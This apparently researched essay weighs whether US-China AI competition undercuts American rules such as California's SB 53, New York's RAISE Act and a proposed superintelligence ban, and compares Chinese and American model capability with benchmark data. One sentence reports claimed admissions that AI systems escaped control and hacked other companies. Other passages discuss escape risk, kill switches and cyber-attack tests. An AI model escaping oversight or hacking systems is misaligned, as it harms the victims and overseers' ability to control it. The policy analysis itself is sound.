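# Does the US-China AI race make American regulation irrelevant, and what would make a lead in AI decisive?

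## The two countries, their AI industries and the American rules in dispute

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. American companies have the strongest models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Several American states have passed laws on AI, and members of Congress have proposed harsher ones. Opponents of these rules point to competition with China. Some argue that American rules cannot matter, because the technology spreads and Chinese companies will build whatever the United States forbids. Others argue that the rules do harm, because they slow American companies down and cause the country to lose its lead.

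"Regulation" covers very different rules in this dispute. One law requires a developer to publish a safety plan, another requires an employer to put a person in charge of a dismissal, and a bill now before Congress would ban anyone from building certain systems. These rules impose different burdens, and Chinese progress has different implications for each.

### How developers make, run and copy a model

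A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, draft a contract or work on a chemistry problem. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random. In training, the developer's computers run the model over an enormous body of text, have it predict the next fragment of a word (a token), and adjust every number slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. The developer then sets it tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the numbers again to favour whatever scored well.

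All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model that uses a trillion parameters at a time and learns from 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take over 3,000 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would take just under four months. The California and New York laws both use 10^26 operations as their threshold.

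Running the finished model takes far less compute per token, roughly two operations per parameter. But a large developer serves many millions of people, and a model that reasons at length or works for hours on a task as an agent produces many tokens. Compute therefore limits both how good a model a country can train and how many copies of it the country can run, which is why Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

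There are two ways to get a capable model without paying the full cost of training one. The simpler is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall it, and users can train its safeguards away. The other way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The copier sends the strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. This works even when the strong model's weights are secret, since the copier needs only its answers.

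### The companies

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. They mostly keep their best models closed, which means the weights stay in data centres the company controls and customers use the model through an app or over the internet. This lets the company refuse requests, look for abuse and cut customers off. However, Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models, and OpenAI has published those of some weaker models.

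China's best-known AI developers are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Zhipu, which makes GLM. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is also a large developer. All of them are subject to Chinese AI rules. Most publish the weights of their leading models, although ByteDance has kept its strongest closed and Alibaba has held back some of its largest. An American business can therefore run a capable Chinese model on its own machines, where neither the Chinese developer nor an American competitor can see what the business does with it.

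### Rules on developers

A rule on developers imposes duties on those who make or release a model, regardless of its later use. The leading example is California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Because this threshold is fixed, it will eventually cover models that are no longer near the frontier. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

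Such a company must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, through weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without supervision, or the model's escape from control. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

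These duties do not include asking permission, so a developer that has published its documents can release the model. The statute does not count dangerous information towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model, in the statute's terms, is a broadly trained general-purpose model. An American developer therefore cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a Chinese one that gives the same answer.

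SB 53 is a state law with nearly national reach, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (18 September 2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. By then, Governor Newsom had also signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks. His order gave state officials until 16 November to advise on stricter amendments, including auditors stationed inside the laboratories and a verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Adopting these would move SB 53 some way from disclosure towards supervision.

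New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered models that had cost more than $100 million in compute to train. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final one uses California's thresholds instead. Large developers must publish a risk framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They must also report safety incidents, under stricter rules than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives a deadline of 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026),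 the act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the law's requirements could grow without a new vote in the legislature.

The federal government has nothing comparable in force. Its nearest equivalent is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to conduct cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Testing is voluntary, and no developer has to wait the full 30 days. Under a separate clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance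 for new models.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days, Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Trump called off the signing of that draft in May, citing competition with China. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not yet tell what the companies had agreed to.

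### Rules on uses

A rule on uses binds whoever applies AI to a particular task. Colorado passed the first broad American law of this type in 2024, covering "high-risk" systems, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people, such as those on jobs or loans. Its main provisions concern transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the old act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

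On 30 September 2026, California added a set of rules on how AI is used, which the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises. Employers may not rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss a worker, and they must disclose when an AI system is the cause of a mass layoff. Doctors keep the right to use their own judgement when a clinical AI tool is involved in a patient's care. Another law in the set, which doesn't regulate AI itself, requires companies that synthesise genes to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. This makes it harder for anyone to use a model's advice to make a pathogen.

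A model's country of origin makes little difference to rules like these. A Colorado lender owes an applicant the same notice whether its software runs on Claude, an American model, or Qwen, a Chinese one.

### Bans on development

A ban on development forbids building a given kind of system, however carefully it is done. The proposal at issue is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. Sanders's office announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which cited recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies.

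The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere, so they evidently accept that an American ban would not be enough by itself.

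The ban's definitions are broad. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill also prohibits systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate such research, and concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories are already building. Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to the bill, but the wording supports this reading. However, the summary also refers to removing dangerous capabilities from systems and reserves destruction for superintelligence itself, so the sponsors may intend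 something milder for existing models.

### Washington, the states and the midterms

Opponents of the state AI laws have tried to use preemption, the constitutional rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In September 2025 a member of the House introduced another temporary moratorium, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) records no action on the bill after its referral to House committees that December.

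On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes from the order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order has to work through the courts or through pressure on the states. Even without a court challenge, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, if that standard is at least roughly as strict.

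Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and will take control in January 2027. A moratorium on state AI laws that puts nothing in their place is probably less likely to pass in the new Congress than in the old one. The Sanders-Casar bill had not passed by early December, and any bill still pending when the old Congress ends in January must be reintroduced. *Reason* reported that Casar told an interviewer in November that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority and might attract Republican votes. That bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

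## Two arguments against American AI rules, stated premise by premise

People who invoke China against American AI rules often call the rules both useless and dangerous in the same speech. These two arguments depend on different facts, and evidence that supports one can weaken the other, so this section writes out each in full.

The futility argument runs as follows:

1. Someone abroad, most likely in China, will build any AI capability that an American rule forbids or delays, whatever the United States does.
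2. Once the capability exists abroad, its effects reach Americans anyway.
3. Therefore the American rule changes nothing.

The lost-lead argument runs as follows:

1. Rules slow American AI development.
2. If American development slows, China takes the lead.
3. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent.
4. Therefore the rules do more harm than good.

The futility argument has the milder conclusion, since a rule that changes nothing does little damage beyond some wasted effort. But its first premise is a strong claim. "Whatever the United States does" means that Chinese companies would get there even without American work to copy, so their being close behind today isn't enough to establish it. The second premise is most plausible for harms that cross borders. Someone in a third country can download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital's computers.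 The premise is much weaker against rules on uses, because those rules bind an American employer or lender whichever country's model it runs.

### Who has made the arguments

Few public figures rely on the futility argument alone. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, came close when he said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation" (quoted in Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*). But he had just complained that regulation would "slow everybody down", which is part of the lost-lead argument. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also combined the two arguments in January 2025, when he wrote that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), collects Sacks's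 statement and many similar ones and treats them as parts of a single doctrine.

Far more people have made the lost-lead argument, and they tend to supply different premises. Vice President J.D. Vance supplied the first in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI supplied the second in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that a patchwork of state laws risked "undermining America's leadership position". Two months later, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas combined both premises when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

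For the third premise, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth stated the comparison most exactly. In connection with his order to build AI into military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a line that Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote. (Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend.)

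Trump summed up the argument as "whoever wins AI wins" on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown the day before. Trump conceded that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but named none (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Some of these statements are weaker than they sound. Everybody agrees that *excessive* regulation is bad. OpenAI objected mainly to many different sets of state rules, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Neither statement implies that a disclosure law like SB 53 would make the country lose its lead.

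### Why proponents fear losing the lead

There are serious reasons for the third premise. Vance pointed out in Paris that authoritarian governments had already used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana predicted that if the Chinese win, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). Cruz has argued that the winning nation's values will dominate AI.

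People who hold this view believe that safety depends on who is ahead. If the best models come from China, then China's companies and government decide what safeguards those models have, and American rules do not apply to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made roughly this claim when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A country that is ahead can also be more cautious, while one that is behind may feel that it cannot.

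Amodei developed this idea in the most detail. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of allied countries build up AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies, which would require a lead large enough to bargain with.

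### How the argument reached Washington

American technology companies used the argument about Chinese competition against other kinds of regulation before the current AI rules existed. They began soon after China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills. Twelve former officials then signed a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to.

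The Biden administration drew a different conclusion from the same rivalry. Transformer describes officials who believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whichever country built it first. The administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. It also required American developers to report on safety, so believing in the race evidently does not require opposing regulation.

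In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing before release, invoked the rivalry with China. Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Lobbyists made the same case for a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The moratorium failed, but opponents of AI rules had more success with Trump. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Zuckerberg both played key roles in persuading him not to sign the May 2026 draft of his order on model testing. By September the industry had split. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Trump and his allies were now dismissing the worries of AI executives as overblown or self-serving.

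Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, is among the main critics of this history. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI was a fiction at the start and in important ways still is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage. He wrote that the real race to AGI was between companies based mostly in the United States. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that these companies use fear of Chinese AGI to lobby against oversight. In April 2026, he and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as "power brokers" in the race. Transformer's history is largely based on that study.

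Much of this is evidence about motives. Transformer reports, citing the *New Yorker*, that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But people who profit from an argument can still be right. Transformer accepts that some proponents are true believers with legitimate concerns, and it discloses that its own main funder also financed think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy. Xi Jinping has used the language of a contest too. Abiri quotes him telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

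### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, leaves aside whether "race" is the right word and concludes that deregulation would bring the security its advocates promise only if three assumptions hold.

One premise is that a burst of unregulated speed would open a lead that rivals could not quickly close. Another is that rules impose costs or delays large enough to matter. (Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, a confusing name because the premise is that regulation creates high drag.) The last is that reaching the frontier first would add more to security than rapid, lightly governed deployment would take away.

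The durable lead is the most useful addition, because the usual statement of the argument leaves it out. The argument requires both that rules would cost the United States its lead and that the country could keep the lead without them. So a testing or reporting law must be able to endanger a lead that would otherwise survive publication, copying and theft. Abiri thinks the lead is not that durable. He cites a popular ranking on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in the 13 months to February 2025. That ranking records which of two answers users prefer, so it may miss larger gaps on harder work.

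Abiri points to industries where good regulation seems to have helped companies, such as British financial technology, but he concedes that bad regulation does hold companies back, as he thinks the Dodd-Frank banking law did. This evidence, mostly from banking, cars and medicines, shows that regulation can place little burden on companies, but not that a particular AI rule would. On security, he argues that careless deployment gives adversaries the same tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons a few months later.

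The lost-lead argument could still succeed in one case. If a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as breakthroughs in defence, he accepts that giving up regulation might be rational even if the lead did not last.

Arbel and Tokson are more moderate. They think an American lead is worth having but does not justify skipping the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to cars or prescription drugs. This seems a fair reading of what the third premise can support without further evidence, because even if losing the lead would be bad, it might not be worse than whatever the rule in question prevents.

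### Whether both arguments can hold

The two arguments rest on opposite assumptions about how fast AI capability spreads. If Chinese companies match each American advance within weeks, an American rule can prevent little from being built, but the US also has hardly any lead to lose. If they need years, the US has a lead worth protecting, and American law can govern every frontier model during that time.

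Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models trail American ones by six months, and that an American safety test delays each release by two months while work on the next model continues. If the Chinese companies work independently, the American lead falls to four months and stays there. During those four months, every model in the world at the new level is subject to the American rule. If Chinese models instead trail by one month, the same test puts China a month ahead, but the United States has given up a lead of only one month.

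A rule that lowers the *rate* of American progress is more serious than one that causes a fixed delay. If American and Chinese companies had been progressing at the same rate and a rule makes the American ones 10% slower, a six-month American lead disappears in five years. The first premise of the lost-lead argument does not distinguish between these two kinds of rule, but how much a given rule threatens the lead depends largely on which kind it resembles.

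All of this assumes that Chinese companies work independently. If they mostly follow American companies, they will reach each capability six months after the Americans do, whenever that is, so an American rule would delay the capability everywhere and preserve the lead. There is some evidence that they follow. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 helped competitors just by proving that the method worked. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises an analysis which concludes that American rules could slow China too. To the extent that this is right, it undermines the first premise of the futility argument and the second premise of the lost-lead argument.

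The simplest way for a defender to keep both arguments is to present them as a dilemma. If capability spreads fast, rules are useless, and if it spreads slowly, they sacrifice some of the American lead, so the United States should avoid them either way. This is consistent, but it proves less than it seems to. If capability spreads fast, a rule gives up little of a lead, so the rivalry with China gives no strong reason to oppose it. If capability spreads slowly, the rule binds the most capable models anywhere and may prevent real harm. The case against it then rests entirely on the premise that losing the lead is worse than that harm.

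A subtler defence is that the same few months can be short for one purpose and long for another. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that experts put the American lead at a few months in January 2026. A few months' delay to a model that can help make a pathogen may do little good, because after that anyone can download such a model, but being a few months ahead in a war might matter a great deal. This may well be the best way to hold both views about present-day models, but it still requires an explanation of why the months are so much less valuable for defence. If a few months of superior AI could decide a war, they should also be enough to repair much of the software that the next Chinese model will be able to break into.

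The defender can also say that capability will spread slowly for the decisive models, although it spreads fast for today's. Arbel and Tokson mention precedents in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades. AI that improves itself might open a gap that followers cannot close. A company could also keep its strongest model to itself, leaving rivals no public outputs to copy.

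Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would happen. Stealth and lithography depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers and people who change jobs. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow self-improvement, so a rival would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely even to superintelligence, unless the advantage is immediately decisive. These are forecasts, and the record of earlier models cannot rule out that exception.

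If the exception is real, the two arguments don't contradict each other, because the futility argument covers ordinary models and the lost-lead argument covers decisive ones. But the defender has then conceded that American rules would bind exactly the systems that the strictest proposals cover, since for a time nobody else could build them. Those systems may also be the most dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end with neither country in control of what it built. The more powerful the defender assumes the decisive model to be, the more a country could gain by leading, and the more harm a safety rule might prevent.

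### The charge of inconsistency over chip sales

Compute limits what Chinese companies can build, so anyone who thinks a lead of a few months is vital has an obvious reason not to sell them advanced chips. Yet some prominent opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, have favoured such sales. In 2025 the Trump administration advanced plans to let the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China if the US government received 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei told the same conference that selling these chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". The charge against these opponents is that they won't tolerate a safety test that might delay American companies by weeks, yet treat exports that might save Chinese companies months as good business.

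Many people who make the lost-lead argument don't apply this double standard. Banks and Representative Brian Mast of Florida want to win the race and also warn against chip sales. Mast's reason is that compute sold for civilian use can also serve the Chinese military, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Representative John Moolenaar, who told a hearing that the United States must keep a "decisive lead", is equally suspicious of China's demand for American chips, as AEI, a conservative think tank, reported. A double standard on Sacks's part would not make any premise of the argument false.

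Sacks replies that it is better to have Chinese AI run on American chips, and so depend on American technology, than to give China a reason to develop its own chips. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, supports controls on the most advanced chips but sees an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, measures success by market share. If no decisive system is about to arrive, a lead of a few months matters less than having the world build on American products. This position is coherent, whether or not selling chips actually produces that dependence.

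Defining the lead as market share, however, removes much of the urgency from the lost-lead argument. A safety test that delays a model by two months would then mean some lost sales, and governments routinely weigh such costs. A rule might even win customers. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, told the Axios conference that the American effort would falter if businesses and consumers did not trust the country's safety framework. Her company profits from that concern, but anyone who measures the race by market share has to take it seriously.

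## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

Estimates from 2026 put Chinese models anywhere from a few weeks to nine months behind American ones. The estimates differ mainly because people use different tests, measure at different times, and define catching up differently. On broad collections of tests, the best public Chinese models have usually been about six months behind since the start of 2025.

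### Three ways to measure the lag

The capability lag is how long one country's models take to reach a level of ability that another country's models have already reached. The most direct way to measure it is to count the months between the releases of the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach a given score on a test. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On one widely used index, no Chinese model scored as high until Zhipu released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, so the lag at that level was eight months.

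This count only works for levels that Chinese models have already reached. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls it the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. Policymakers usually want to know this second gap, but any figure for it is a forecast.

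Another method is to subtract the best Chinese score from the best American score on a single date. This is easy and always up to date, but it gives the gap in points or per cent, and converting that to months requires a rate of progress. Analysts can also fit a line through each country's record scores over time and measure how many months apart the lines are. Fitted lines smooth out the effect of when models happen to be released, but they also hide any recent change of pace.

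The measured gap depends heavily on release dates. On any given day, the backward-looking gap is the time since American models passed the best Chinese score. It drops when a Chinese company releases a model that sets a new Chinese record, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Measuring just after a big Chinese release therefore gives an unusually small gap.

The claims that the American lead had vanished date from such a week. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote on 22 July that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model.)

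### Counting months on a broad index

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record of the lag. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. The statistical method, which comes from school testing, estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150.

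Chinese AI models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. An American model led Epoch's index throughout the period.

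Epoch AI has since published scores as of 1 September 2026, so the lag can be measured directly for more recent models. The table lists every American model that set a record from September 2024 onwards, alongside the first Chinese model to score at least as high.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 |
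| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |
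| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |

These lags average a little over six months. Most of the scores are uncertain by about two points either way, which is nearly two months of progress at the recent pace, so each row is only a rough estimate. The table omits three later record-holders because no Chinese model had matched them by 1 September. The oldest, GPT-5.4 Pro, had been out for almost six months by then.

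### Why an eight-point gap can be a four-month lag

A separate study by Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points between 1 January and 28 May 2026. People often quote the study as a measure of the Chinese lag because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

These two numbers look inconsistent. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes roughly seven months.

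Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can pass this test while its best-estimate score is still a few points lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

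The remaining month probably comes from the uneven pace of releases. The frontier rises in jumps, while dividing by 14 points a year assumes a smooth rise. The best American score stayed at about 150 from August 2025 until mid-November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151 in April 2026. Epoch's method counts back to the last day the leading model scored no higher than that, which was in November, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Counting from GPT-5's release in August gives more than eight months. Assuming a smooth rise gives a lag between these two on average, though not for every model.

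The closed models had been clearly better for about four months, and their lead equaled about seven months of typical progress. The seven-month figure is probably the better guide to how long the open models would take to close the gap if they improved at that pace.

The same difference in method makes it risky to read the fall from seven months in one Epoch study to four in the other as China catching up. Epoch had earlier made a similar comparison of open and closed models for 2023 to October 2025, nearly the same period as the seven-month figure, and found a lag of only three months. By that measure, the lag has grown slightly, from three months to four. The open group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series, which were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024.

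### Unpublished tests

The longest well-documented estimate of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) at the US Department of Commerce, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), weighted the fields equally and combined the results with a statistical method much like Epoch's. It then fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models, which were also roughly eight months apart.

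DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look about as good as American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains the disagreement. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, and 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Top models now get nearly everything right on these tests, so the scores can no longer show how much better one model is than another.

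V4 did much worse on harder or unpublished tests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. It scored 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles that the organisers keep mostly private, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges.

Private benchmarks matter because developers can tune models to public ones, and the questions in public benchmarks can leak into training data. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and says this is a likely reason its four-month figure is too low.

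CAISI, an American agency, was testing a rival country's product, and outsiders cannot check its results on an unpublished test. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the graduate science questions. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance.

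Epoch's index supports CAISI's verdict on V4. The model scored 149, just below GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model released four days before V4, scored two points higher, so eight months may slightly overstate how far behind China's best model was.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but stayed well behind on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, had models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20.

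The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The test covers one field and does not measure the lag in months. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

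### User votes and percentage gaps

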